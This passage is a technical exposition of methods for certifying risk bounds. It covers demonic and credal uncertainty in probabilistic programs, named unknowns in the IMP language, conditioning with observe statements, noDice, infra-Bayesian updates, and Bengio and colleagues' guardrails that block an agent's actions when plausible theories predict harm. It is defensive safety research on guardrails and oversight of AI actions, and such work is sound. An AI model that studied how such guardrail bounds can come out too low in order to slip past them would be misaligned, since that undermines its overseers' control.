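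Demonic choice does not have this problem. Both brakes fail with probability at most 0.02², or 0.0004, whether the demon chooses p once or twice. In general, splitting one demonic choice into two can raise the bound but never lower it, because the demon may still choose the same value both times. Developers who don't know whether two components share an unknown can therefore give each component its own demonic choice, though this may loosen the bound.

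They cannot do the same with a credal set if each component draws from its own prior. If the credence in the higher failure rate can lie anywhere between 0.01 and 0.10, the upper probability of a double failure is 0.0000409 with one draw of p for both brakes, but only 0.0000084 with a separate draw for each. Choosing the credence demonically for each brake does not remove this underestimate, because p is still drawn at random once per brake.

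### Sets of distributions and the order of composition

The order of two lines in a program can matter even if neither uses the other's result. In the obstacle program, neither line mentions the other's variable, but swapping them changes the bound from 1/2 to 1. Computer scientists describe the general problem with monads.

A monad specifies what kind of result a program has and how to run one program after another. For programs with only random choice, the result is a probability distribution, and running a second program means averaging its results over the outcomes of the first. For programs with both random and demonic choice, the standard monad is the convex powerset monad, whose results are convex sets of distributions. To combine two programs, one picks a distribution from the first program's set, then picks a distribution from the second program's set for each possible outcome, and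 averages these second picks over the outcomes. The combined result is the set of averages from every possible combination of picks.

The pick may differ from one outcome to the next. In the coin-first program, one can pick "blocked = left" after the coin has sent the robot left and "blocked = right" after it has sent the robot right. In the fact-first program, the coin has the same distribution whichever side is blocked, so the blocked side can't be matched to the robot's direction in this way. The order of two programs can therefore matter even when neither uses the other's result, which means that the convex powerset monad is not commutative.

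Even finding a monad for both kinds of choice was difficult. The usual way to combine two monads requires a distributive law, here a uniform rule for turning a random choice among sets into a set of random choices. In 2006, Daniele Varacca and Glynn Winskel published Gordon Plotkin's proof that no such law exists for distributions and ordinary sets. The difficulty appears when a fair coin toss picks between two copies of C ⊓ D. The toss should change nothing, so the possible results should be C and D. But if the demon settles each copy separately, it can choose C in one and D in the other, which adds an even mixture of C and D to the results.

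Varacca and Winskel's construction gives up the principle that a coin toss between identical programs changes nothing. Convex sets are another solution, because they already contain the mixture that the toss would produce. Liell-Cock and Staton point out that neither construction is commutative.

Nor can one simply add commutativity to the usual laws. Liell-Cock and Staton reproduce a known derivation of what would follow:

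```
C ⊓ D
  =  (C ⊓ D) [1/2] (C ⊓ D)       a coin toss between copies changes nothing
  =  (C ⊓ D) [1/2] (D ⊓ C)       the order of the demon's options is irrelevant
  =  (C [1/2] D) ⊓ (D [1/2] C)   the two kinds of choice change places
  =  (C [1/2] D) ⊓ (C [1/2] D)   a fair coin treats both sides alike
  =  C [1/2] D                   a demonic choice between copies changes nothing
```

Although each step looks harmless, together they replace complete ignorance with a probability of 1/2 for each branch, the assignment Kaminski warned against. The third step fails for the convex powerset monad. This blocks the conclusion but also makes the monad non-commutative.

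### Naming the unknowns

Liell-Cock and Staton trace the difficulty to an ambiguity about which unknown is which. Their basic unknown is a Knightian choice, a draw from an urn that holds balls marked "true" and "false" in an unknown ratio. Each urn allows only one draw, so nobody can learn the ratio by drawing repeatedly.

They compare two programs that return a colour:

```
shared:     x := unknown ;
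            if coin then ( if x then red else green )
                    else ( if x then red else blue )

separate:   x := unknown ;  y := unknown ;
            if coin then ( if x then red else green )
                    else ( if y then red else blue )
```

In the shared program, the result is certainly red if x is true, and is green or blue with equal probability if x is false. The credal set is the line segment between these two distributions. The separate program allows two more cases, because x and y can differ. If only x is true, the result is red or blue with equal probability, and if only y is true, it is red or green with equal probability. The credal set is now a quadrilateral with these four distributions as its vertices, and the shared program's line segment is one of its diagonals.

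The two programs agree on the lower and upper probability of every event. Green, for example, has a probability between 0 and 1/2 in both, and "red or green" has a probability between 1/2 and 1. The programs differ only in the possible expected values of other quantities. If green is worth 10, blue is worth −10 and red is worth 0, the shared program's expected value is always 0, because green and blue are equally likely. In the separate program, it can be anything from −5 to 5. A regulator who compares only the probabilities of events would miss this difference. The same comparison also fails to distinguish the programs "fair" and "unfair", which Morgan and colleagues used to justify reasoning with expectations.

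Liell-Cock and Staton then show that ordinary program rewriting turns the shared program into the separate one. They use commutativity to move the coin toss ahead of the unknown, and the standard law for conditionals to move the unknown into both branches, so that each branch has its own line drawing an unknown. They then rename the variable in one branch, add an unused draw to each, and use the same laws to move both draws back to the start as two separate unknowns. A semantics that obeys all these laws must therefore give the two programs the same meaning.

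The mistake arises when the unknown appears in both branches, because the text no longer shows whether the branches draw from one urn or two. Their remedy is to name the urn. If both branches draw from urn a₁, the two draws stay linked, because renaming a variable does not change which urn its value came from. If one branch draws from a₁ and the other from a₂, the draws are separate.

Mathematically, a program with a set of names A is a function that takes an assignment of true or false to each name and returns a probability distribution over results. All the values are fixed before the program runs, so it doesn't matter where in the program a value is looked up. In the obstacle example, a named choice of the blocked side gives a bound of 1/2 wherever it appears in the program.

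Names can also describe an unknown that depends on what the robot does. For the cyclist who swerves, the program uses one name if the robot goes left and another if it goes right. The two names can then have different values, and the bound is 1 again. The programmer has to state this dependence, whereas in pGCL the order of the lines implies it.

The label that records a program's names is called its grade, and the resulting structure is a graded monad. When one program runs after another, the combined grade contains both sets of names, and the two sets must not overlap. Without this rule, two unrelated components that used the same name would be linked by accident.

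### Tighter bounds and the need for names

Liell-Cock and Staton prove two theorems about this construction. The first compares two ways to get a credal set for a program made of several parts. One method combines the named parts and then drops the names. The other turns each part into a credal set and then combines the sets with the convex powerset monad. The first method's set always lies inside the second's, so its risk bound is never higher and can be lower.

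The proof depends on the difference between the parked lorry and the cyclist. With named unknowns, the second part of the program uses the same values whatever the first part produced. Combining the sets is equivalent to giving the second part a separate copy of its unknowns for each outcome of the first. These copies can all agree, so the combined set contains the set obtained with named unknowns.

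In the colour example, suppose the first part is the coin toss and the second part draws the unknown and picks the colour. Keeping the names until the end gives the line and an expected value of exactly 0. Turning the parts into sets first gives the quadrilateral and a range from −5 to 5.

The lower bound is an improvement only if the branches share an unknown. If the developers give one name to two unrelated facts, the program leaves out cases that could happen, and the bound may be too low. The type system cannot detect this mistake.

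The second theorem, called maximality, explains why the names cannot be removed to simplify the semantics. For example, a program that returns the value of a₁ and one that returns its opposite have the same credal set, which contains every distribution over true and false. But they behave differently inside a larger program that tosses a fair coin, runs the given program on heads, reports a₁ on tails, and marks its output with the side that came up. The values reported on heads and tails always agree for the first program and always differ for the second, so the larger programs have different credal sets.

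The general proof uses the same method, with a larger program that outputs the values of all the unknowns in half of its runs. Each assignment of values then produces its own vertex of the credal set, and that vertex shows what the given program does under that assignment. If a semantics gave equal meanings to two programs that behave differently under some assignment, it would therefore either fail to distinguish two different credal sets or break one of the laws of composition.

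The theory covers programs with finitely many outcomes and no loops. Liell-Cock and Staton describe iteration as an open problem, because a loop could create an unlimited number of unknowns. A program can still repeat a step a fixed number of times, as in the robot's ten crossings, because each repetition can be written out.

### IMP and the cost of shared unknowns

In their 2026 paper, Liell-Cock and Staton turn the theory into IMP, a small language that runs inside Haskell. A program's type lists the names of its unknowns. If two components run in sequence and both use the name "a", the compiler rejects the program with a duplicate-name error. To reuse a component, the programmer attaches a tag to each call, so the unknown "f" becomes "move1.f" in one call and "move2.f" in the next. Separate branches of a conditional may use the same name, as the shared colour program requires.

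The ban on duplicates also prevents an ambiguity. Two draws from "a" in a row could mean one result used twice or two tosses of a coin with the same unknown bias. IMP allows neither reading, so the programmer has to write out the intended one.

IMP's command for a coin whose bias lies in a given interval makes a Knightian choice between the two ends. That is correct for a single toss. But if a programmer makes this choice once for the coin with a bias between 0.1 and 0.9 and uses the selected bias for two tosses, the largest probability of different results is 0.18 instead of 0.5. The endpoint version of the pGCL program has the same error. The programmer can avoid it by encoding a finer list of biases. Four named unknowns have 16 combinations of values, which is enough for the nine biases from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, and the bound is then correct.

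To calculate bounds, IMP translates a program into binary decision diagrams, which are graphs where each node tests one true-or-false variable and paths can share nodes. Every coin toss and every named unknown becomes a variable, and a name that appears in two branches refers to the same variable in both. Multiplying the weights along each path to a result, then adding these products, gives the result's probability. A toss of a known coin has fixed weights, such as 1/3 and 2/3, but the weights of a Knightian unknown remain unspecified until the user asks for a bound.

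The same diagram supports three methods of inference.

| Method | What it calculates | Cost with k unknowns | Quality of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact enumeration | one pass for each combination of true and false | 2ᵏ passes | exact |
| gradient search | the result and its slope at each trial point | one longer pass per step | can miss the worst case |
| interval arithmetic | a range at every node | one pass | sound, possibly loose |

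Liell-Cock and Staton note that computing exact bounds is #P-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. A much faster exact method that works for every program is therefore unlikely. They expect many models to have few enough unknowns for enumeration to work.

Gradient search starts with a weight of 0.5 for each unknown. Each pass calculates the expected value and its rate of change with respect to each weight, then moves the weights in the direction that makes the expected value worse. Repeating the search from random starting points makes it less likely to stop short of the worst case, but it can still do so.

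Interval arithmetic lets the weight of each of an unknown's two possible values range from 0 to 1. Its bounds are loose partly because it doesn't require the two weights to add up to 1. It also handles the diagram for each result separately, so the same unknown can be true in one diagram and false in another, as if it were two separate unknowns. On the shared colour program, it gives a range of −5 to 5 for the expected value, although the correct answer is exactly 0. Naming the unknown in the program prevents this mistake in the exact methods but not in the fast interval method.

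Liell-Cock and Staton compare the methods on a version of Ellsberg's urn with N colours. One colour has a known probability of 1/N, and N − 2 unknowns determine how the rest is divided among the other colours. With 15 colours, exact enumeration needs 8,192 passes and interval arithmetic needs one. Gradient search takes a fixed number of steps, but its results were accurate only up to nine colours.

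For a risk certificate, a verifier can start with interval arithmetic, which takes less computation than enumeration, and stop if the bound meets the limit. If it doesn't, the verifier needs enumeration to tell whether the system is dangerous or the calculation treated related unknowns as independent.

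## Updating on observations inside the proof

Suppose again that the developers run ten trial crossings and see no crash. They can use this record to compute a confidence region before the proof begins, or they can write the record into the program, so that one proof covers both what they learned from the trials and the risk that remains.

### The observe statement

Probabilistic programming languages have a command for this purpose. The statement "observe b" lets a run continue if condition b holds and discards the run otherwise. Dividing by the total probability of the surviving runs makes their probabilities add up to 1 again. For the robot, with the prior that gives M2 a credence of 0.05, the program is

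```
( p := 0.001 [0.95] p := 0.02 ) ;
ten crossings ;
observe (not crashed) ;
ten crossings
```

The wp rule for the new command is simple, because a discarded run contributes nothing:

```
wp( observe b , f )  =  [b] · f
```

By itself, this rule gives the probability that the trials are safe and the robot crashes later. The regulator wants the probability of a later crash given that the trials were safe, which requires a division. Jansen, Kaminski and colleagues (2015), in *Conditioning in Probabilistic Programming*, define the conditional weakest preexpectation as

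```
cwp( C , f )  =  wp( C , f ) / wlp( C , 1 )
```

The denominator is the probability that no observation fails, with endless runs counted as passing.

In *Conditioning*, a chapter of his thesis, Kaminski carries the numerator and denominator backwards through the program as a pair and divides only at the end. If a model makes the observation impossible, the pair is (0, 0), which is well defined even though 0/0 is not. For an undamaged robot, the pairs are as follows.

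| Point in the program | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| before the last ten crossings | 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ | 1 |
| before the ten trials | (1 − p)¹⁰ · (1 − (1 − p)¹⁰) | (1 − p)¹⁰ |
| before the draw of p | 0.0168 | 0.9814 |

The conditional risk is 0.0168 / 0.9814, or about 1.7 percent. Before the trials it was 1.9 percent.

Jansen and colleagues also give a procedure that removes observations from a program. It moves each observation towards the start and adjusts the probabilities of the random choices on the way. For the robot, the opening choice becomes

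```
p := 0.001 [0.958] p := 0.02
```

and the trial crossings can no longer end in a crash. The new opening line is the posterior, and the procedure also returns 0.9814, the probability that the trials would be safe.

If a program may not stop, a conditional probability can depend on whether endless runs are counted. Jansen and colleagues describe a program that tosses a fair coin and runs forever on one result. On the other, it tosses two more fair coins and observes that at least one shows heads. The probability that the last coin shows heads is 2/7 if the denominator includes endless runs and 2/3 if it does not. Including them makes risk easier to bound, because an upper bound on the ratio then needs an upper bound on wp and a lower bound on wlp, and simple invariant rules exist for both. But a regulator who knows that the run has ended should use 2/3. Proving termination first is safer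 because the two definitions then agree.

### Ten safe crossings under each representation

One can update a credal set by applying Bayes' rule to each member separately. Liell-Cock and Staton note that Bayes' rule extends to credal sets in a standard way. The language IMP also has an observe command. For the robot, only the two ends of the interval need checking, because the posterior credence in M2 rises with the prior.

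| Credence in M2 before the trials | Credence in M2 after | Risk bound before | Risk bound after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.042 | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| 0.01 to 0.10 | 0.008 to 0.084 | 2.7% | 2.4% |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 18.3% | 18.3% |

Ten crossings are weak evidence, so the first two rows change little. With 125 safe crossings, the top of the interval would fall from 0.10 to 0.01. The last row would not change, because it includes the prior that is certain of M2, and no record possible under M2 can shift that prior.

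A demonic choice between M1 and M2 gives the same bound as the last row, so it has the same problem. After a thousand safe crossings the bound is still 18.3 percent, although the probability of that record under M2 is less than two in a billion. A demonic bound falls only when the data rule out a model completely, as one safe crossing rules out the model in which every crossing ends in a crash.

Developers could delete any model that gives the record a probability below some threshold, but the threshold brings back the failure probability δ that comes with a confidence region.

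### No local rule for demonic choice

When the demonic choice comes at the start, one can condition each branch separately and take the larger risk. Choices in the middle of a program are harder to handle. For awp, the max rule calculates the value of C₁ ⊓ C₂ from the values of C₁ and C₂. Federico Olmedo and colleagues showed in 2018 that, under mild assumptions, no such rule can exist for conditional values.

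Gürtler and Kaminski give a program that shows the difficulty. It tosses a fair coin and runs either C or a demonic choice between A and B:

```
C [1/2] ( A ⊓ B )

C :  return true with probability 0.75
A :  observe a coin with bias 0.5 ;   return true with probability 0.5
B :  observe a coin with bias 0.05 ;  return true with probability 0.05
```

Let "true" stand for harm. Taken alone, A has a conditional risk of 1/2 and B of 1/20, so a demon that compares them locally will choose A. In the whole program, the choices give

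```
A :  ( 0.5·0.75 + 0.5·0.5·0.5 )   / ( 0.5 + 0.5·0.5 )   =  2/3
B :  ( 0.5·0.75 + 0.5·0.05·0.05 ) / ( 0.5 + 0.5·0.05 )  =  301/420
```

The value for B is about 0.717, so B is worse for the regulator. A verifier that used the local comparison would report 2/3 as the upper bound, which is too low.

B is worse because its observation fails 95 percent of the time, and discarding those runs gives more weight to C, where harm is likely. Jansen and colleagues prove that, for programs without demonic choice, conditioning is equivalent to restarting the program whenever an observation fails. A failed observation therefore carries as much risk as a fresh run. If that risk is 0.717, then A's risk is 0.5 · 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.717, or 0.608, and B's is 0.05 · 0.05 + 0.95 · 0.717, or 0.683. Changing C's probability from 0.75 to 0.55 makes A the worse option again, although A and B themselves haven't changed.

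The 2015 paper by Jansen and colleagues, including Olmedo, already proves that conditional averages can't be computed from the values of a program's branches under two assumptions. The first is that the value of a random choice depends only on its probability and the values of its branches. The second is that a demonic choice always takes the value of one of its two branches, and that these two values alone determine which. Suppose the demon wants to make x small and can either set x to 2 or run a program that fails an observation half the time and otherwise sets x to 2 + ε, where 0 < ε < 1/2. Alone, the options are worth 2 and 2 + ε, so the demon sets x to 2. Now put the choice on one side of a fair coin toss whose other side sets x to 1. The conditional average is 3/2 if the demon sets x to 2 and (4 + ε)/3 if it runs the program. The second is smaller, so the demon should have run the program.

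### Two ways to keep the context

The proof relies on the demon rejecting one branch before the rest of the program is known. A regulator with a fixed limit can avoid this. Let N be the probability that every observation passes and harm follows, let D be the probability that every observation passes, and let t be the limit. For a program that always stops,

```
N / D  ≤  t      exactly when      N + t · (1 − D)  ≤  t
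```

The left side of the second inequality is an ordinary expected value in which harm counts as 1 and a failed observation counts as the limit t, so a verifier can maximise it with the usual awp rules. In the example, the program breaks a limit of 0.70 because the maximum is 0.709, but it meets a limit of 0.72, where the maximum is 0.718. Each pass checks one limit, and repeated passes with different limits narrow down the smallest limit the program meets.

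Alternatively, the verifier can keep every combination of values that some resolution achieves. In *Multiobjective Preexpectation Reasoning for Probabilistic Programs*, Verscht, Mertens and colleagues (2026) present backward rules that return a set of such combinations instead of one number. They developed the rules for planning problems with several goals, such as a robot reaching its destination and having time to spare. Their rule for nondeterministic choice keeps the combinations from both branches and all mixtures of them.

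The same idea works here if the two quantities are the probability of harm and the probability of a failed observation. Option A gives 0.5 and 0.25, while option B gives 0.376 and 0.475. Neither option is higher in both quantities, so the calculation keeps both until the final division, which shows that B has the higher conditional risk. This avoids the impossibility result because the value of the choice is now a set that contains both branches. However, the sets can grow with every further choice.

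### noDice

Gürtler and Kaminski's tool noDice also postpones the division until it has the whole program. It extends Dice, which calculates probabilities for programs with discrete random choices.

The tool translates the program into two logical formulas. One gives the program's output for each combination of coin tosses and nondeterministic choices, and the other is true when every observation succeeds. The tool then combines them into a decision diagram with an endpoint for each possible output and one for rejected runs. The diagram merges situations that lead to the same results and skips choices that no longer matter.

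The tool then turns the diagram into a Markov decision process. A node for a coin toss becomes a state that branches at random, and a node for a nondeterministic choice becomes a state where a scheduler picks the next step. The choices must stay in program order, for the same reason as in the obstacle program. The tool then finds the largest probability of a given output among runs that are not rejected, using an algorithm from Storm, a program that checks properties of Markov decision processes. Gürtler and Kaminski prove that this probability equals the maximum over all resolutions of the original program.

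The main example is a plane that is about to land while a vehicle crosses the runway. The vehicle starts to the left of the runway and, in each of three time steps, moves one place to the right with probability 0.5 or 0.75, chosen nondeterministically. A sensor reports the true position with probability 0.9 and otherwise picks one of the three positions at random. Given the reports "left", "on the runway" and "right", in that order, noDice calculates that the vehicle is still on the runway with a probability of at most about 3.6 percent. The bound uses the sensor data but no prior over the vehicle's speeds. Gürtler and Kaminski warn that replacing each nondeterministic choice with a fair coin, though easier, could give a result arbitrarily far below the true maximum.

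They compared noDice with Storm working directly on the full decision process.

| Benchmark | noDice | Storm |
|---|---|---|
| runway with 45 positions and 45 measurements | 1.5 s | 8.7 s |
| medical network (Hepar2) with some nondeterministic inputs | 0.3 s | 24 s |
| logic problem with 40 nondeterministic variables | 20 s | no answer in 20 minutes |
| alarm network with some nondeterministic inputs | 162 s | 5 s |
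| packet forwarding, largest case | 67 s | 0.1 s |
| contract exchange, largest case | 234 s | 0.3 s |

noDice tends to do well when a problem has many variables, and Storm when a few variables describe the whole state. In the largest runway problem, noDice reduced about a million states to 2,200. It spends almost all of its time building the diagram, so adding nondeterministic choices hardly slows it down. The algorithm for conditional probability takes no longer when the observed event is rare, which is useful for evidence about accidents.

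The tool handles only loop-free programs with bounded numbers and discrete random choices. The robot's ten trials and ten further crossings fit these limits. If the program starts with a nondeterministic choice between M1 and M2, the answer is 18.3 percent, so a better algorithm does not make demonic choice any more responsive to data. The prototype calculates probabilities to within one in a million, which is precise enough for a 5 percent limit but not for a limit of one in a million.

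### Observations that widen every interval

Updating a credal set member by member narrowed the robot's interval slightly. It can also do the opposite. Return to the robot that tosses a fair coin to pick a side of the road, and suppose that the obstacle is on the left with a probability q between 0.1 and 0.9. Before anyone knows the result of the toss, the probability of a collision is

```
1/2 · q  +  1/2 · (1 − q)   =   1/2
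```

for every q in the range, so the lower and upper probabilities are both exactly 1/2.

Now the operators learn which side the robot picked. It collides with probability q if it went left and 1 − q if it went right, and each of these can be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. Either way, the exact probability of 1/2 widens to an interval from 0.1 to 0.9, an effect statisticians call dilation.

Dilation cannot happen with a single prior, because the probability before an observation is then an average of the possible probabilities after it. The same is true of each member of the credal set here. For q = 0.9, the collision probability becomes 0.9 if the robot went left and 0.1 if it went right, which average to 1/2. But a different member gives the highest collision probability after each observation, so the upper probability is 0.9 in both cases.

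Critics find it absurd that true and free information should leave someone with a weaker bound, especially when they know in advance that it will. The usual defence is that the bound of 1/2 came from the coin, which made it irrelevant that the operators didn't know where the obstacle was. Once they know which side the robot took, their ignorance matters again, and the wide interval accurately describes what they know. This defence seems right for certificates. A bound of 1/2 is correct for a trip whose side is still to be decided, and 0.9 is correct once the robot is known to have gone left, so a certificate should state what information it assumes.

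### Plans made before and after an observation

The defence is less convincing when the operators have to act. Suppose a collision carries a loss of 100 and cancelling the trip a loss of 60. The operators learn which side the robot has picked before deciding whether to cancel, and they judge each plan by its largest expected loss over the credal set.

Before the toss, they compare plans. Letting the robot go regardless of which side it picks has an expected cost of 50 for every q. Always cancelling costs 60. Letting it go only if it picks left costs 50q + 30, which can be as high as 75, and by symmetry letting it go only if it picks right has the same maximum. The best plan is to let it go whichever side it picks.

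After the toss, the operators update each member of the set. Letting the robot go then has a worst expected cost of 90, while cancelling still costs 60, so they cancel. They would also have cancelled if it had picked the other side. Their cost is therefore certain to be 60, although their original plan had an expected cost of 50 under every member of the set. This is dynamic inconsistency, because the operators abandon their plan after an observation they had already allowed for. They would accept an extra cost of up to 10 to avoid learning the side, which is the aversion to information that Elga noted in the rule Γ-maximin.

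One remedy is to choose the plan at the start and keep to it. This is straightforward in a program logic, because the plan can be an ordinary conditional that checks the side, and awp gives the worst expected cost of the whole program without conditioning on anything. But someone has to write down in advance what the system will do after every possible observation, which may not be practical for a system that learns over a long period.

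Another remedy is to enlarge the credal set until it is rectangular, so that q may differ depending on whether the robot goes left or right. The worst-case collision probability is then 0.9 from the start. The operators plan to cancel and later do cancel, so they are consistent, but they pay 60 instead of 50 because the enlarged set treats the parked lorry like the cyclist who swerves towards the robot.

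### The infra-Bayesian update

In 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed changing the update rule instead of the set of distributions. Their theory, infra-Bayesianism, is meant for learners whose environment is too complicated to appear among their hypotheses. It uses worst-case expected values over sets of distributions, and its updates also account for value in the branches that did not occur.

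An ordinary update on an event E keeps the part of each distribution inside E and scales it up to a total of 1. The infra-Bayesian update keeps this part at its original size and adds a constant, which is the expected value of what would have happened outside E. Kosoy and Appel work with utilities and take the smallest expected value. For costs, the mirror image is

```
worst cost of f  =  the largest value, over all P in K, of
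                    E_P( [E] · f )  +  E_P( [not E] · g )
```

where f is the cost of an action inside E and g is the cost outside E under the existing plan. Each member of the updated set is therefore a pair: a measure whose total may be less than 1, and a constant.

Suppose the robot has gone left and the plan for the right was to let it go. The constant is then 1/2 · (1 − q) · 100, or 50(1 − q). The two options cost

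```
let it go :  1/2 · q · 100  +  50(1 − q)   =  50          for every q
cancel    :  1/2 · 60       +  50(1 − q)   =  at most 75
```

so the operators let the robot go, as they had planned. This works in general, because the formula gives the cost of the whole plan as it looked before the observation. Two actions inside E therefore have the same order before and after the update, as long as the plan outside E is the same.

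To be consistent in this way, the operators have to know what they would have done if the robot had gone right, and their decision now depends on it. A critic who shares Elga's view that choices with the same consequences deserve the same treatment will ask why a collision that can no longer happen should affect what to do on the left side of the road.

The updated numbers are not bounds on conditional risk, which is a more serious problem for a risk certificate. Kosoy and Appel rescale the values after an update so that a constant cost keeps its own value. Here this means subtracting 45, the worst cost when the left branch costs nothing, and dividing by 1/2. Cancelling then keeps its cost of 60, but letting the robot go has a cost of only 10, which would correspond to a collision probability of 0.1 when the actual probability could be 0.9. The figure is low because the worst case for the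 right branch has the obstacle on the right, where it leaves the left fairly safe. The figure is suitable for choosing between actions, but a regulator who read it as a risk bound would be badly misled.

The update also changes what we can learn from safe crossings when the choice between M1 and M2 is demonic. Because the update doesn't rescale the measures, a model that predicted the data poorly now counts for less. How much less depends on g, which here is the loss assigned to a crash during the trials.

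| Cost of a crash during the trials | Rescaled risk after 10 safe trials | After 152 safe trials |
|---|---|---|
| none | 15.1% | 1.0% |
| the same as a later crash | 18.3% | 18.3% |

If a crash during the trials carries no penalty, M2 has less and less effect on the result, and after 152 safe crossings M1 determines it. If a crash during the trials carries the same penalty as a later one, M2 remains the worst case for the whole plan, so the figure never falls.

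If M2 is right, the risk after the trials is 18.3 percent, so the 15.1 percent in the table is not a bound on that risk either. Before rescaling, however, the calculation that assigns 0 to trial crashes shows that, under either model, the probability that the robot passes ten trials and then crashes in the next ten crossings is at most 14.9 percent. With a thousand trials, it is at most 0.4 percent. These bounds apply to the whole procedure of testing and then deploying, and the developers can prove them with awp before the first trial.

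## Bounding harm over the theories that the data leave plausible

A bound on testing and then deploying applies to the whole procedure, but an operator often has to decide about one action now, using the data collected so far. A demonic bound barely changes with those data, and the other theories can dominate a posterior average when the correct one has little weight. Bengio and colleagues combine the two approaches by updating a prior with Bayes' rule, setting aside the theories with too little posterior weight and taking the worst case over the rest.

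A "theory" here is a world model. The set of theories can be infinite but must be countable, and it must include the true theory, which generates the data and has a prior probability above zero. Harm is a binary variable, and every theory gives a probability of harm for each action in each situation. Before each action, a guardrail calculates an upper bound on the probability of harm under the true theory and blocks the action if the bound is above a limit.

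### Independent observations

The simpler of their two results assumes that the observations are independent draws from one distribution and that no two theories are the same distribution. By a theorem of Joseph Doob from 1949, the posterior weight of the true theory then tends to 1. Write w(i) for the posterior weight of theory i and h(i) for its probability of harm. The cautious theory c is the one with the largest product w · h. Once the true theory has the largest weight,

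```
w(true) · h(c)   ≥   w(c) · h(c)   ≥   w(true) · h(true)
```

and dividing by w(true) shows that h(c) is at least h(true).

The theorem guarantees that this moment will come but does not determine when. In the robot example, with a credence of 0.95 in M1 and 0.05 in M2, the products after ten safe trials are 0.0095 for M1 and 0.0076 for M2, so M1 is the cautious theory and the bound is 1.0 percent. If M2 is true, the real risk is 18 times higher than the bound, and the developers cannot tell that they stopped too early.

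### How far the true theory's weight can fall

An agent's choices affect what it observes next, so its data are rarely independent. For this case, Bengio and colleagues define a theory as a distribution over whole sequences of observations. The true theory's weight may no longer tend to 1, but it is unlikely ever to fall far below its prior.

The proof follows the quantity 1/w(true). Let P_i(z) be the probability that theory i gives to the next observation z, and let w′ be the weights after that observation. Under the true theory,

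```
expected value of 1/w′(true)
  =  sum over z of   P_true(z) · ( sum over i of w(i) · P_i(z) ) / ( w(true) · P_true(z) )
  ≤  ( sum over i of   w(i) · ( sum over z of P_i(z) ) ) / w(true)
  =  1/w(true)
```

The second line is an inequality because the first sum leaves out observations that are impossible under the true theory. So 1/w(true) never rises on average, which makes it a supermartingale. For example, if M2 is true and has a credence of 0.05, the quantity starts at 20. A safe crossing raises it to 20.37 and a crash lowers it to 1.95. The average, 0.98 · 20.37 + 0.02 · 1.95, is again 20.

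In 1939, Jean Ville extended Markov's inequality to processes of this kind. A non-negative supermartingale that starts at s has a probability of at most s/λ of ever reaching λ. Here s is 1/prior(true), and setting λ to 1/(δ · prior(true)) gives

```
P( w(true) ever falls below δ · prior(true) )   ≤   δ
```

Bengio and colleagues compare the quantity to the price of a share that gains nothing on average. Such a share can have at most a one in a hundred chance of rising a hundredfold, because otherwise buying it would be profitable on average.

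The word "ever" means that developers can check the data as often as they like and stop whenever they like. With δ at 0.01, the floor for M2 is 0.0005. If every crossing from the start were safe, M2 would fall below that floor at the 243rd crossing, and a run that long has a probability of 0.7 percent if M2 is true. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), a review of the statistical methods based on Ville's inequality, calls the inequality "quite tight" in practice.

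### From the weak bound to the plausible set

The true theory is on the list, so w(true) · h(true) cannot exceed the largest product w · h. Dividing by the floor for w(true) gives the weak harm bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

```
h(true)   ≤   ( largest w(i) · h(i) on the list ) / ( δ · prior(true) )
```

Suppose the true theory has a prior of 0.01 and δ is 0.01, so the denominator is 0.0001. A theory with a posterior of 0.00001 that predicts certain harm then contributes 0.00001/0.0001, or 0.1. This theory alone makes the bound at least 10 percent, although it adds only a thousandth of a percentage point to the average risk. The bound is also poor when the data have left almost all the posterior weight on the true theory. If that theory's harm probability is 0.001, the bound is about 10, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

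The stronger bound avoids the division by restricting the list. Rank the theories by posterior weight, highest first, and choose a number α between 0 and 1. The theory in position n belongs to the plausible set exactly when

```
w(n)   ≥   α · ( w(1) + w(2) + … + w(n) )
```

This set comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda, where it contains the hypotheses that an imitating AI treats as plausible about the person it copies. The top theory always qualifies, so the set is never empty. A fixed cut-off on weight could exclude every theory. If a thousand theories each have weight 0.001, a cut-off of 0.01 removes them all, while the ranking rule with α at 0.01 keeps a hundred. The set is also finite, because each new member multiplies the running total of the weights by at least 1/(1 − α) and the total cannot exceed 1. With α at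 0.0001 and a top weight of 0.5, the set has at most about 6,900 members.

For the same reason, every theory with a weight of at least α is in the set. If α is less than δ · prior(true), the true theory stays above α unless its weight falls through the floor. So with probability at least 1 − δ, for all times and all actions,

```
h(true)   ≤   the largest h(i) in the plausible set
```

For example, the robot's crash probability could be 0.001, 0.02 or 0.05, with priors of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.01. Any of the three may be true, so α must be below δ times the smallest prior, which is 0.0001 when δ is 0.01. The table uses α = 0.00009 and assumes that every trial is safe.

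| Safe trials | Crash probabilities in the plausible set | Bound for ten crossings | Posterior average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001, 0.02, 0.05 | 40.1% | 2.3% |
| 95 | 0.001, 0.02 | 18.3% | 1.1% |
| 333 | 0.001 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The average harm over the theories would have met the regulator's 5 percent limit before the first trial. The bound over the plausible set meets it only after 333 safe crossings, because the harm a theory predicts counts in full until the data exclude that theory from the set.

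### An exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a small problem in which software can calculate the posterior exactly. An agent chooses between ten arms of a slot machine for up to 25 turns. Each arm has ten known features, each either 0 or 1, and its average reward is the number of its features that also appear in a hidden list. The agent starts by assigning equal probability to all 1,024 possible lists and learns from the rewards, which vary randomly around each arm's average. The agent seeks high rewards, but if a reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends.

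The experiment ran 10,000 episodes with each of four guardrails. One used the true theory, which no real system could do, and another used the posterior average. The third used the cautious theory from the independent case, whose assumptions fail here, and the fourth used the plausible set. With a strict limit on the probability of harm, the agent never died under the posterior average, but with a looser limit it died often and generally earned less than under the true theory. The plausible set's results depended strongly on α. With α near 0, it blocked almost everything, so deaths and rewards were both low, while with α near 1 it blocked little and the agent died often. At intermediate values of α, it did about as well as the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The cautious theory was about as restrictive as a plausible set with a low α.

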